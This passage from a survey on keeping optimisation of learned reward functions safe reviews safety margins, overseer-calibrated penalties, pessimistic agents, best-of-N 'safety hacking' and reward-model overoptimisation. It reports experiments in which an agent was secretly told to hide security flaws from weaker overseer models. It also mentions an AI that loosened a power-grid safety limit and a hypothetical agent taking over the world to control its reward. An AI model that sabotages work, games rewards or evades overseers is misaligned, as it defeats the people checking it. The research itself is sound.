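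Even designers with a safe baseline and a good estimate of q would have reasons to optimise harder than that estimate allows. Another commenter on Gillen's proposal expects that people will always be tempted to let the AI optimise a little harder, since each increase does little damage until one goes too far. In the table of guaranteed scores, a company that lowered q from 0.5 to 0.1 would see its learned score rise from 7.5 to 9.5. If k is 1, the guaranteed score would fall from 5.5 to −0.5, but the company would not see that. A competitor that lowered q would appear to have the better product. Gillen accepts that this is a problem, though he hopes people will be less inclined to change a calculated limit than one chosen by hand.

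## How large must the safety margin be, and who can set it?

A safety margin applies to each plan separately, whereas a limit on optimisation restricts good and bad plans alike. The AI may carry out a plan only if the plan's learned score exceeds the tolerability threshold by at least the margin, which must be large enough to cover any error in that score.

### The threshold plus the error

Suppose the learned function R̂ never overrates a plan by more than e. If the AI accepts only plans with a learned score of at least τ + e, then for every accepted plan π

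V(π; R*) ≥ V(π; R̂) − e ≥ τ.

The outcome is tolerable however hard the AI searches among the accepted plans. Underrating a plan doesn't threaten safety, though it makes the AI reject plans people would have liked. The earlier bound for uniform errors limited regret to 2e, while this rule guarantees that the outcome meets the threshold.

A single margin for every plan can be much larger than some plans need. In the four-plan example, take R1, R2 and R3 as the class and suppose the AI has learned R2. The largest error is again 30, for plan B. No plan scores 30 under R2, so the AI leaves things as they are. If each plan has its own margin, modest change passes, because R2 overrates it by at most 1 and it still scores 2 after its margin. A plan's learned score minus its own exact margin is its lowest score across the class, which is the score that worst-case planning uses.

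Designers rarely have the class written down, so they have to estimate e. They can measure it on plans that people have already judged, but the plans a capable AI scores highest will often be unlike those.

Engineers meet the same difficulty when they tune machines. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, searches for the best setting by trial and must avoid any setting whose true score falls below a safety threshold. A statistical model predicts the score of each untried setting, with an uncertainty. SafeOpt tries a setting only if the prediction, minus a multiple of the uncertainty, stays above the threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) explains that the multiple depends on a number B, which limits how rough the true score function can be. With perfect measurements the multiple is B, and no trial is unsafe if B is correct. But suppose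 a setting has a predicted score 3 above the threshold and an uncertainty of 1. A designer who believes that B is 2 will approve it, but if B is really 4, the true score could be 1 below the threshold.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that nobody can currently derive B from what engineers usually know. A guess that is too low can easily lead to unsafe trials, and one that is far too high can leave the algorithm stuck because no untried setting looks safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can ensure that algorithms whose safety depends on B are safe in practice. Replacing B with a limit on how fast the score changes between settings doesn't help much, since that limit is about as hard to estimate. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates B from the data, aiming to overestimate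 it, and proves a safety theorem for the resulting algorithm. Any such estimate has to assume something about the untried settings, because a finite set of measurements also fits a function with a deep, narrow dip between two measured settings.

### Learning the margin from mistakes

The margin can also start as a guess and change with experience. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, consider an agent that proposes several actions and gives each a utility score U. One of the proposals is a baseline, such as doing nothing, which they assume causes no harm. Several overseers, which might be smaller AI models, also score every action. An action's penalty Δ adds up how far each overseer's score for it differs from that overseer's score for the baseline, in either direction. The agent then takes the action with the highest

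U − λΔ.

Suppose two overseers give the baseline scores of 8 and 7, and give another action 6 and 8. That action's Δ is 3. If λ is 0.5, its safety margin is 1.5, so its utility must exceed the baseline's by more than 1.5.

Some value of λ removes all harm if the overseers can tell harmful actions from the baseline. Let g be the largest utility advantage that any action has over the baseline, and κ the smallest penalty on any harmful action. A harmful action gains at most g and loses at least λκ, so it can't beat the baseline when λ is at least g/κ. If g is 1 and κ is 0.25, a λ of 4 is enough. Errors in the overseers' scores can raise the required λ sharply. If the overseers' largest errors add up to 0.1, κ could fall by twice that, to 0.05, and λ would have to be 20. If the errors add up to 0.125, κ could be 0, and no finite λ is sure to work.

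The number κ describes every harmful action the agent might ever propose, so designers can't read it off a sample. Overman and Bayati therefore adjust λ during use. After each action, someone observes its loss ℓ, between 0 and 1, and the algorithm updates

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where α is the loss rate that the user will accept and η sets the size of the steps. With η at 0.3 and α at 0.05, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one harmful action, which keeps the long-run rate at one in twenty. Over n decisions, the average loss is at most

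α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is the level at which the agent always falls back on the baseline. If λ̄ is 4 and λ₀ is 0, the limit is 9.8 per cent over 300 decisions and 5.5 per cent over 3,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks.

The algorithm lowers λ after every harmless action until another harmful outcome occurs, so it does not settle at a λ that removes all harm. Setting α to 0 would stop λ from ever falling, and in this example the agent could then cause at most 14 harmful outcomes before it always chose the baseline. That limit might suit a shop's recommendation system, but even one harmful outcome may be too many if the harm is a catastrophe.

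Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. For each issue, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a short, a medium and a long attempt at a fix. Half the time, at random, it received a secret instruction to hide a security flaw in the long attempt. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers, each seeing the proposed fix and four random files. The short attempt was the baseline. The last column of the table, calculated separately, gives the expected share of issues solved by a rule that ignores the overseers and picks the long attempt at random, just often enough to reach the same rate of sabotage.

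| Rule | Sabotaged fixes chosen | Issues solved | Issues solved by random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the short attempt | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the long attempt | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

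The sabotage rate stayed near or below the target, as the theorem predicts. But the overseers' judgement added at most 1.2 percentage points to the issues solved, or about four issues out of 300. Most of the safety came from knowing, after each choice, whether the fix had been sabotaged. Fast adjustment helped when conditions changed. In a test where the share of sabotaged long attempts jumped from 20 to 80 per cent, the method's sabotage rate was 6.1 per cent against a target of 5, compared with 18.2 per cent for a majority vote with an adjustable cutoff.

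Results were better in a text adventure game with moral choices. An unconstrained agent committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5 per cent and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate fell to 12.7 per cent and the reward was 55.5. With a target of 5 per cent, the rate fell to 6.2 per cent but the reward was 39.5, not far above the 35.0 for always choosing the baseline. The baseline in this game was the action for which another AI model counted the fewest violations, so the method needed a fairly good detector of harm in advance.

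Undetected harm makes the margin shrink. If each observed loss can be up to 0.1 too low, the true loss rate can exceed the target by 0.1. An AI like the one that edited the power grid's simulator would show no losses, and λ would keep falling. Overman and Bayati say their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes because it controls a long-run rate.

### Setting the margin from a safe record

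Prinster and colleagues set the margin before the new policy acts, so nobody has to wait for it to cause harm. They start with a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is already within the user's tolerance α, and a new policy π₁ that someone has optimised for reward. They combine the two into a policy that takes each action with a probability proportional to

min(π₁(a), β × π₀(a)).

A very small β reproduces the safe policy, and a very large β gives the new policy. The cap resembles a quantilizer's, but the safe policy's record determines how large the cap is.

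The designers don't know how the world will respond to the new policy, but they know exactly how often each policy would take each action. They can therefore estimate the combined policy's loss from old records by giving more weight to actions it would take more often. Suppose a medical chatbot's safe policy gives bold answers 10 per cent of the time, and one in five bold answers contains a false claim. Its cautious answers contain none, so its loss is 2 per cent. The new policy gives bold answers 90 per cent of the time. If the user tolerates a loss of 5 per cent, the combined policy can give bold answers 25 per cent of the time.

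The method counts the next, unseen action as though it did the greatest possible harm, which makes it more cautious when there are fewer records. In this example, it allows 24 per cent bold answers with 1,000 records that match these rates, but only 17 per cent with 100. To choose β, it starts from the safest value, raises β step by step, and stops before the first value whose estimated loss exceeds the tolerance. It does not estimate the loss for many values and keep the boldest one that looks safe, because some values will look safe by luck.

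The promise concerns an average. The expected loss is at most

α + max(α, M − α) × ε,

where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one record were different. With α at 0.05, M at 1 and ε at 0.02, the limit is 6.9 per cent. The average runs over users' situations and over the records that the designers happened to collect. A policy could meet it while failing half the time on one question in ten. The theorem also assumes that the situations people bring don't change, that the designers can compute each policy's probabilities, and that both policies can take the same actions. It uses exact weights as well, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments approximate them.

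In tests on three data sets (robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use), an algorithm chose which examples to learn from, and some choices broke a constraint. The method held violations at the target of 20 per cent, and in some cases the resulting model was more accurate than one trained without the limit. In simulated biological sequence design, more than 80 per cent of an uncontrolled policy's proposals soon became unusable. Moderate control, with tolerances above 60 per cent, gave slightly better designs because the policy wasted fewer attempts. In another task, the method stayed below a 40 per cent limit at each of three settings of a standard optimiser, while the optimiser alone exceeded it. All these tolerances are far looser than anyone would accept for a serious harm.

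The safe policy also has to be the one that people actually trust, but developers often have only a model that imitates trusted people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed that staying close to an imitation gives little protection in new situations. Their idealised imitator weighs every computable hypothesis about how people behave, including "people act as usual until some event E, then do whatever maximises the AI's reward". If E has never happened, no past behaviour contradicts this hypothesis. It is penalised only for the extra code needed to describe E and the reward function, so the imitator gives it some small probability, and an AI that optimises hard can follow it.

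This takes at most a fixed amount of divergence from the imitator, however much data the imitator has seen. If the extra code amounts to 200 bits, an AI that may diverge by 0.001 bits per step can diverge enough after 200,000 steps. More data helps only by using up simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues proved that these run out extremely slowly. They also trained an open language model, Mixtral, to maximise a reward while staying close to its original behaviour. The original model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the training exploited this, with a result they describe as bad but not catastrophic. As a fix, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

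### Assuming the worst about anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) also describes an agent that asks for help. The agent holds many world models, each a hypothesis about what its actions lead to and what reward follows, and updates their probabilities with experience. It selects models in order of probability until their combined probability reaches β, then applies worst-case planning to them. A mentor, who might be a person, can act in the agent's place. The agent is more likely to hand over control when the mentor seems able to do much better than the agent's worst-case reward, and it always does so when that reward is 0 for every policy.

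Cohen gives an informal example in a forum post with the same title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020). An agent on a computer in Oxford might think its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, or on which keys someone presses on a particular keyboard. An agent that gave enough weight to the keyboard hypothesis would take over the world, if it could, to control the keys. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses predicts a takeover would leave the operators unsatisfied, so the plan's worst-case reward is low.

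The formal result covers any event E that has never happened. For each E there is a world model that matches the true one until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Nothing the agent observes beforehand can refute this model. If it is among the models the agent keeps, any plan that causes E has a worst case of 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

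1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model and c is how probable the model with E is, relative to the true one.

A more complicated event needs a higher β. If each extra bit of code halves a model's probability, an event that takes k bits to describe has a c of about 1 in 2ᵏ. Suppose w is 0.5 and the designers want 99 per cent confidence. The share of its belief that the agent may ignore is then:

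| Length of the event's description | Largest share of belief the agent may ignore |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | 5 in a million |
| 20 bits | 5 in a billion |
| 50 bits | 4 in a billion billion |

Fifty bits is about six characters of text, and a program that recognised a real disaster would surely be longer. But the designers can set β for a harm that nobody has defined, without writing the program that would recognise it. They need only an upper limit on the program's length and on the time and memory it uses. Cohen's example of such a harm is "everyone is probably about to be dead".

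A value of β that is high enough for one event also covers every simpler event, harmless or not. If the mentor had never cured a disease, such an agent would be as reluctant to cure one as to start an epidemic. Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor and almost never has to ask for help. It can also outperform a mentor who tosses a coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, because it ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, whatever β is. But these results hold only in the limit, with no estimate of how long the agent takes to reach this performance.

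Cohen isn't sure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to be safe, and thinks it might never become much better than people. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that the design raises the same doubt as penalties for impact, which is whether any method that ignores what people value can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other AI systems.

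The guarantee covers only actions that cause E immediately. An action that makes E likely later counts as a different event, which may take more code to describe. The guarantee also requires that the mentor won't cause the harm and that the agent's models include the true world. Nobody can run the agent except with very simple sets of models, and Cohen warns that practical approximations might lose the safety results.

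### Searching past a safety check

Chatbot developers often add a much simpler kind of margin to best-of-N search. A learned safety model rejects answers that score below a cutoff, and the reward model then picks from the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show how this can fail in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They call it "safety hacking" when the search selects an unsafe answer that passes the learned check.

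Suppose one answer in 1,000 is unsafe but passes the safety check, and the reward model rates it very slightly above the safe answers. The more answers the system searches, the more likely it is to find and choose an unsafe one. The chance is 0.1 per cent with one answer and 99.3 per cent with 5,000. Both learned models can still look accurate, because the safety model's typical error (root mean square) can be as low as about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward model's can be even lower. Wachi and colleagues proved that an unsafe choice becomes almost certain as the system searches more answers if, among those that pass the check, unsafe ones are sufficiently more common than safe ones at the very highest learned rewards.

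In a simulated example, 39 per cent of answers were safe and passed the safety check, 1 per cent were unsafe and passed, and the check correctly rejected the rest. The reward model's errors were five times as large on the unsafe answers that passed. The chance of choosing an unsafe answer rose from 2.3 per cent with one candidate to 99.96 per cent with 8,192. The cutoff was 0.8, and the safety model scored safe answers at 0.95 and the unsafe ones that passed at 0.90. Raising the cutoff to 0.92 would have removed every unsafe answer without rejecting any safe ones, but choosing that cutoff requires knowing how the safety model scores unsafe answers.

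With real models the effect was smaller. Wachi and colleagues used 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and drew 256 answers to each from an open language model. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety model, at a strict cutoff of 0.95, and a separate classifier judged which answers were really harmful. With a reward model called Beaver, the share of harmful choices rose from 9.1 per cent with one answer to 13.4 per cent with 256. With another reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8 per cent. Both reward models chose from the same filtered answers, so the difference came from how they ranked them.

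Limiting how far the final choice may depart from a random choice among the accepted answers stops the risk from growing with N. If 1 per cent of accepted answers are unsafe and the chi-squared divergence from a random choice is at most 4, the chance of an unsafe choice can't exceed about 21 per cent. But the limit doesn't remove the unsafe answers, and it can lead to more harmful choices. With Skywork and 256 answers, the limited version made harmful choices 8.7 per cent of the time, more than the unlimited one.

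Search also weakens the margin in Overman and Bayati's proposition. κ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action the agent might propose, so extra proposals can lower it but never raise it. Their agent wrote only three fixes per issue. If an agent searched thousands of fixes for a sabotaged one that the overseers scored almost the same as the baseline, κ would fall towards 0, and the λ needed to remove all harm would grow without limit.

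### What designers need to know first

Each method replaces the unknown error e with something else that its designers must know or supply.

| Method | What designers must know or supply | What follows if they are right |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold plus error | The most that the learned function can overrate any plan | Every accepted plan is tolerable |
| SafeOpt | A limit on the roughness of the true score | With high probability, no unsafe trial |
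| Overman and Bayati | A harmless baseline and accurate reports of each loss | A long-run loss rate near the chosen one |
| Prinster and colleagues | A safe policy, its labelled record and stable conditions | An average loss near the chosen one |
| Cohen and Hutter | A trusted mentor, a set of models that includes the true world, and a limit on the harm's complexity | Probably no first-time harm up to that complexity |
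| Limited search after a safety check | The share of accepted answers that are unsafe | A risk that stops growing with more search |

Users, regulators or the people affected could reasonably choose a tolerance such as α, because it expresses how much harm they will accept. The entries in the middle column are facts about the world, and nobody can make them true by choosing them.

Some of these facts are hard to establish for a harm that has never happened. Suppose a regulator sets a tolerance of one catastrophe in a million decisions. Prinster and colleagues' method counts the next action as a catastrophe, so it would need about a million catastrophe-free records just to approve the safe policy. Letting the new policy make some action ten times as likely would take about 10 million records, and people would have to label every one correctly. Overman and Bayati's algorithm would learn nothing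 about the danger until the first catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter's agent needs no record of past catastrophes, but its designers would have to set an upper bound on the complexity of a harm they have never seen.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* recommends basing safety only on assumptions that practitioners consider reliable, and leaves the user to judge which those are. Someone tuning a machine may be able to defend a limit on measurement noise, because they can check it in a workshop. For a reward function learned from people, the equivalent assumption would be a limit on how much it overrates plans that no person has judged.

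## Has pessimism worked in training language models?

Nobody knows how far a reward model overrates answers that people have never judged, so researchers who train language models have tried using a substitute they can calculate, the reward model's uncertainty about each answer. The more uncertain the reward model is, the more they lower the answer's score. In several tests this kind of pessimism reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, mainly because reward models can be wrong in ways that their uncertainty doesn't reflect.

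### Quality that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the problem that pessimism targets. Paying people to grade every answer would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

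The gold score rose at first and then fell, even while the smaller model's score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original. Two formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-n search: gold score = d × (a − b × d);
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d).

The constant a sets how fast quality improves at the start, and b sets how soon the reward model's errors reverse that improvement. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n search peaks at 1 with about 147 answers, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then held in a test with 60,000.

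Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their errors came to dominate later. More data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 work never found an explicit law for the effect of the amount of data. With such a law, developers could work out how far from the original model their preference data justify moving.

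The usual safeguard, a KL penalty, did no better than stopping early. At any given distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They also used the second formula to estimate how much the gold score would rise if developers split the optimisation into k stages and trained a new reward model on fresh comparisons from labellers for each. The estimated gain is b × d × ln k, provided a and b stay the same. With b at 0.25 and d at 4, four stages would add about 1.4.

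The problem persists without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on the human choices themselves, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgments and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted DPO and similar methods. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers changed the curve but didn't stop the fall in quality.

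### Several reward models instead of one

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where their scores differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose five reward models score an off-topic answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all five score a decent answer 1.8. Using the mean score favors the off-topic answer, 2 to 1.8. Using the lowest score favors the decent answer, 1.8 to 1. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance from the mean also favors the decent answer, 1.8 to 1.6, because the off-topic answer's scores have a variance of 4. Using the lowest score gives the strongest protection, since only one model has to avoid overrating the answer. In tests with synthetic labels, the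 pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the same idea with human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, then turned each into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two reward models built on different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, for both summaries and chat.

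In best-of-n search on a summarisation task, a single large reward model led to summaries that beat the original model's 85.3 per cent of the time. Using an ensemble of five reward models built on the same language model raised this to 87.3 per cent, and building them on five different language models raised it to 90 per cent. The rule for combining the scores mattered much less. The plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the lowest score was worse overall. Most of the gain therefore came from using varied reward models, not from pessimism about their disagreements.

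Under reinforcement learning, which moves a model much further than best-of-n does, quality sometimes fell while the training reward was still rising. This happened most with single reward models. With the more varied ensembles, it happened only at the smallest size, at least as measured by a larger reward model.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for patterns in the trained models' output that appeared in neither the original model's output nor the human data. In the preference data, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected chat answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the source. Models trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a summary with few claims contains few errors.

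The ensembles missed these hacks because every member rewarded them. Raters had slightly preferred longer summaries, so each reward model learned that longer was better and extrapolated this to lengths no rater had seen. Ensemble members tend to disagree about close calls but agree too often about cases far from their training data, and optimisation pushes a language model towards those cases.

### One formula behind the rules

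Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the three ways of combining scores are cases of a single formula. They treat an answer's reward r as a random quantity with a probability distribution, and imagine an adversary who may replace that distribution with a worse one. The adversary pays a price of β times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest value the adversary can reach is

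pessimistic score = −β × ln(average of e^(−r/β)).

When β is very large, any change costs too much and the score is the mean. When β is close to 0, changes are almost free and the score is the lowest reward in the ensemble. If the distribution is a bell curve, the formula becomes exactly

mean − variance / (2β).

Suppose β is 0.25. An answer with a mean reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 2 − 1/0.5 = 0. One with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 1 − 0.04/0.5 = 0.92, so training should favor this second answer despite its lower mean. If β were 1, the scores would be 1.5 and 0.98, and training should favor the first.

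In RLHF, β already sets the strength of the KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues propose using the same number for both purposes, so that developers have one fewer setting to tune. They say the two purposes are distinct and needn't share a value.

The bell-curve shortcut can also be too pessimistic. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −1. With β at 0.25, the full formula gives about −0.6, while the shortcut gives −1.8, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, because the finer shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a handful of models. The variance is also hard to estimate. With five models its typical error is about 71 per cent, so a penalty that ought to be 2 could easily be off by 1.4.

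The variance term in the formula has a minus sign because the derivation assumes an adversary. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version in which the language model averages over its uncertainty instead of guarding against it. There the variance term has a plus sign, so the first answer would score 4 and the second 1.08. Assuming an adversary is reasonable when a strong optimiser is exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Their paper reports no training runs, so the case for using β to set the penalty rests on the derivation.

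### Pessimism in choosing answers

Liu and colleagues, who learned each rater's reliability along with the reward function, made best-of-n search pessimistic by picking the answer whose confidence interval had the highest lower end. They trained the reward function on a set of 42,306 comparisons, holding back a fifth to choose settings. They then drew up to 128 answers to each of 805 prompts from a model with 7 billion parameters, and a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored the chosen answers.

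The table gives the average scores. The last two columns are for a variant that also penalises answers unlike those the model typically gives.

| Answers per prompt | Ordinary | Pessimistic | Ordinary, favouring typical answers | Pessimistic, favouring typical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 387.2 | 386.0 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 358.8 | 364.2 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | 359.9 | 371.9 |
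| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | 352.9 | 355.4 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 342.5 | 345.9 |

Counting two further variants, the pessimistic choice scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons. But the gains were small compared with the decline that pessimism was supposed to prevent. Between 40 and 128 answers, the ordinary and pessimistic methods each lost 50 points. Favouring typical answers helped far more than pessimism, adding between 64 and 134 points to the ordinary method's score.

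The confidence intervals account only for the limited number of comparisons. With four times as many comparisons, the intervals would be half as wide, even around scores that are wrong because the reward function uses the wrong features of an answer. Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall of the pessimistic choice shrinks at the same rate, assuming the true reward is a weighted sum of known features.

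### Pessimism in preference training

Some researchers build the caution into training instead. Hahami and colleagues list several attempts, including reward models fine-tuned to be pessimistic and the pessimistic objectives for preference-based training that Gupta and colleagues proposed in 2025. The fullest test among the newer work is of PEPO, an ensemble version of DPO that Barla, Nevali and colleagues present in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026).

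PEPO divides the preference data into equal parts and trains one lightly modified copy of the language model on each. To answer a prompt, it gives each possible answer the lowest probability that any copy gives it, apart from a correction for each copy's general level, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one copy gives three answers probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and another gives them 10, 30 and 60. The average favours the first answer. The lowest values are 10, 20 and 10, which rescale to 25, 50 and 25, so PEPO favours the second answer, the only one to which both copies give at least 20 per cent.

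Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons between answers from many different models, and tested on the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. Llama 3 70B judged whether each new answer beat the starting model's. With ordinary DPO, the win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. Stopping when the loss on held-out comparisons was lowest didn't help, because the model at that point was not the best one. With two or three copies, PEPO's win rate rose and then stayed level.

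They also compared PEPO with two existing methods that resist over-optimisation. χ²PO adds a chi-squared penalty for leaving the starting model's behaviour, and the other method combines DPO with imitation of the answers in the data. Each figure is a win rate in per cent from the method's best pass through the data.

| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
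| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

The margins exceed the sampling error of about 1.5 points, but every run used the same random seed. The comparison also favors PEPO, because the proofs behind the other two methods require knowledge of the process that produced the answers in the data, and nobody has that knowledge when the answers come from a mixture of other companies' models. Many developers also lack it, so the comparison is a fair test of the methods in practice, though not at their best.

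PEPO's regret against any chosen policy provably depends on how well the data cover that policy's answers, whereas ordinary DPO needs data that cover every policy. But the proof applies only to a finite list of prompts and answers, and the required number of copies grows with the list. For 1,000 prompts with 1,000 possible answers each, and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the theorem requires 84 copies. The experiments used two to four, and adding copies beyond the best number made the 7-billion-parameter models worse because each copy saw less data.

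The exact version was also too slow to use widely. It draws an answer from one copy and accepts it only as often as the copy least likely to give that answer would. As training went on, the copies' answers overlapped less, and running the benchmark took about 80 hours on one graphics processor. The results in the table come from a faster approximation, which applies the lowest-probability rule to one token at a time and takes about an hour and a quarter.

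### When a cautious start led to more hacking

Caution at one stage of training may not carry over to the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3-14B, an open language model, with DPO at three levels of β (0.310, 1.000 and 2.379). A higher β keeps the model closer to its starting behaviour. They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, using the average score from three small reward models as the reward and the number of correct answers as the true measure.

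They measured hacking by dividing the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracting the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward, and adding up the positive differences over the run. The highest β, which gave the most cautious start, had the highest damage score at 145.8, compared with 43.0 for the middle β and 31.1 for the lowest.

Their explanation is that a strong penalty concentrates the model on a narrow range of answers, which leaves it few ways to get better at the real task. Within that range, they argue, the three reward models also disagree more, so the optimiser soon finds answers that some of them score too highly.

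Their own measurements support only part of this. The reward models' disagreement did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the variety of the model's output, measured by its entropy, was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three levels of β, and the most cautious version gained a little variety during the second stage. In theory, too, more caution leaves more variety. If a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, the ideal DPO solution picks the better answer 96 per cent of the time at the lowest β and 60 per cent at the highest. The proof in the paper's appendix reaches the same conclusion, but the main text states the opposite.

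The damage score is fragile as well. In the least cautious run, the difference fell as low as −3 million. The formula divides by the starting accuracy plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so a starting accuracy of 0 would produce such a number if accuracy later reached about 36 per cent. By the paper's definition, a negative difference means that accuracy grew faster than the reward, but Sahoo and colleagues read it as a sign that the reward was too high. The penalty in the second stage also grew with β, so the three runs differed in more than their starting points. Three results would fall into rising order by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that three values of β and one family of models are too few to generalise from.

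Their result is still a reason to doubt that a model that is safe to deploy is also a safe starting point for further training. The second stage maximised the mean of the three reward models, with no penalty for disagreement between them. Nobody has yet shown whether a pessimistic reward in that stage would have removed the difference between the runs.

### What the tests measure

Almost all of these numbers are averages over ordinary prompts. A win rate of 90 per cent is the same whether the losing summaries are a little dull or dangerously wrong. None of these experiments counted intolerable answers the way Overman and Bayati counted sabotaged software fixes.

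The judges are also mostly other models. Gao and colleagues define the gold model's scores as the truth, so their curves can't show any gap between the labels and what the labellers wanted. They also note that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that their formulas may not hold for models that can. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges, one trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. The other, PaLM 2, was not trained on those data, and its ratings showed more hacking.

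The members of an ensemble trained on the same data share the same blind spots. Suppose five reward models all overrate lists and give a list that is worthless to the reader a mean score of 3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With β at 0.25, the pessimistic score is 2.98. A larger ensemble wouldn't help if its members shared the error. A smaller β wouldn't help either, because it moves the score toward the lowest of the five, which is also close to 3. Eisenstein and colleagues found the bias toward lists by examining the trained model's answers by hand and comparing them with the ones people had preferred.

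## Can the AI be kept correctable instead?

All the methods so far depend on something chosen in advance, such as a candidate class, a baseline policy or a penalty, and they fail if that choice doesn't account for the error that matters. Another approach is to assume that the learned reward function will be wrong and rely on people to repair it. The AI then doesn't have to behave tolerably under every candidate from the start, but people have to notice each serious error while the damage is still reversible, and the AI has to let them fix it.

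### Feedback that continues after training

The minimum amount of information that Marklund and colleagues calculated for a safe objective assumes that the designer instructs the AI only once. They list three ways in which continual updates would help:

- the designer can watch the AI act and give feedback;
- the AI can ask the designer about outcomes it is unsure of;
- the AI can learn from its environment what the designer wants.

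In the power grid example, an engineer might object after noticing that the AI had loosened a safety limit. The AI might instead ask before loosening it, or work out from maintenance records why the limit was there.

All of these can fail. Engineers can't object to a change they don't see. An AI that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. Maintenance records help only if the AI makes the right assumptions about how they reflect what people want. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

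### Repairing a reward function

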